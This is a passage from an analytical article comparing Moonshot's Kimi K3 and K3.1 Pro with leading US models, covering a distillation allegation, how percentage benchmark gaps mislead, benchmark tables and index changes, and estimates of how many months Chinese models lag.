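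The allegation also matters for policy, because restricting access to US models would put Chinese models further behind if distillation explains much of K3's closeness. If distillation explains little of it, the restrictions would barely change the gap, and US companies would lose customers. scaling01 notes that Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones since about autumn 2025, but lists several explanations besides distillation, including that catching up is easier than making an advance first.

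### From 6% to 3%

K3 came out between two figures that seemed to show the gap closing. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, and China Daily reported a figure of around 3% in October. The June figure predates K3, so it doesn't reflect its performance. K3 may explain some of the later fall, provided both figures belong to the same series.

Bloomberg's percentage gaps, which probably rest on LiveBench scores, don't measure a lag in months or a share of total capability. On a test with a maximum score, the percentage gap can halve while the models stay equally far apart. For example, if the best US model scores 80% and the best Chinese model scores 6% lower, at 75.2%, the US model's odds of success are 1.3 times as high. If the scores later rise to 90% and 87.3%, the gap falls to 3%, but the US model's odds are still 1.3 times as high.

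### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, in late October. Franzen lists the scores Moonshot used to compare it with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Some come from Moonshot's own tests and others from elsewhere.

| Test | K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon (long coding projects) | 51.7 | 46.3 | 42.5 |
| OfficeQA Pro v2 (financial documents) | 64.4 | 62.2 | 54.4 |
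| Agents' Last Exam (complex agent tasks) | 43.2 | 42.6 | 41.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (computer tasks) | 65.7 | 66.4 | 58.2 |
| BenchCAD (3D reconstruction) | 92.7 | 96.2 | 95.9 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (research tasks) | 38.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 |

K3.1 Pro is level with or ahead of the two US models in coding and office work, but 25 to 30 points behind in science. That helps explain why it dropped from just above Astra to 11 points below it when Artificial Analysis changed its index a few days later. Research tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science make up 15% of the new index. If K3.1 Pro trails by as much on those tasks as it does in Moonshot's table, they alone account for 4.5 points of its deficit to Astra and 3.8 points of its deficit to Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis had also found it 9 points behind Opus 5.5 on Humanity's Last Exam and 7 behind on CritPt, and harder versions of these two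 tests each make up 10% of the new index.

Cyber scores became harder to interpret after Moonshot said it had reduced its new model's ability to carry out attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). But the model scored 64% on Artificial Analysis' cyber index, up from K3's 41%. The index may cover skills that Moonshot didn't limit, or the model may only be weaker at attacks than it would otherwise have been. When a developer limits a skill on purpose, a low score no longer shows that the developer couldn't have built a stronger model.

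### The deficit to Claude Fable 5.2

By EconoTimes' December figure, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 index points behind the leading closed models. Subtracting different scores gives two other deficits.

| Subtraction | Deficit | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| 65 − 55 | 10 points | Fable 5.2 on version 5 with K3.1 Pro on version 4.3.2 |
| 58 − 46 or 47 | 11–12 points | Both on version 5, but with October's leader, Opus 5.5 |
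| 65 − 46 or 47 | 18–19 points | Both on version 5, with Fable 5.2 |

The last row shows how far Kimi K3 was behind the leading US models in late November. The first row is invalid because the scales differ, and the second was correct for about two weeks.

### The estimate of nine months

In November, Ahmed reported that Chinese models might lag by up to nine months, while Raschka put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. Nine months is too long for K3.1 Pro on practical work, because K3 was already comparable to Opus 4.8, which dates from late May, and K3.1 Pro scored 11 points higher than K3 on the same version of the index. K3.1 Pro's lag on those tasks was therefore less than five months at release and at most about six by the end of November.

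Nine months is easier to defend as a forecast of how long a Chinese developer will need to match the newest US models. In July, scaling01's central estimate was that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview on 23 December 2026, about eight and a half months after Mythos Preview was announced in April. The 90% range was seven to ten and a half months.
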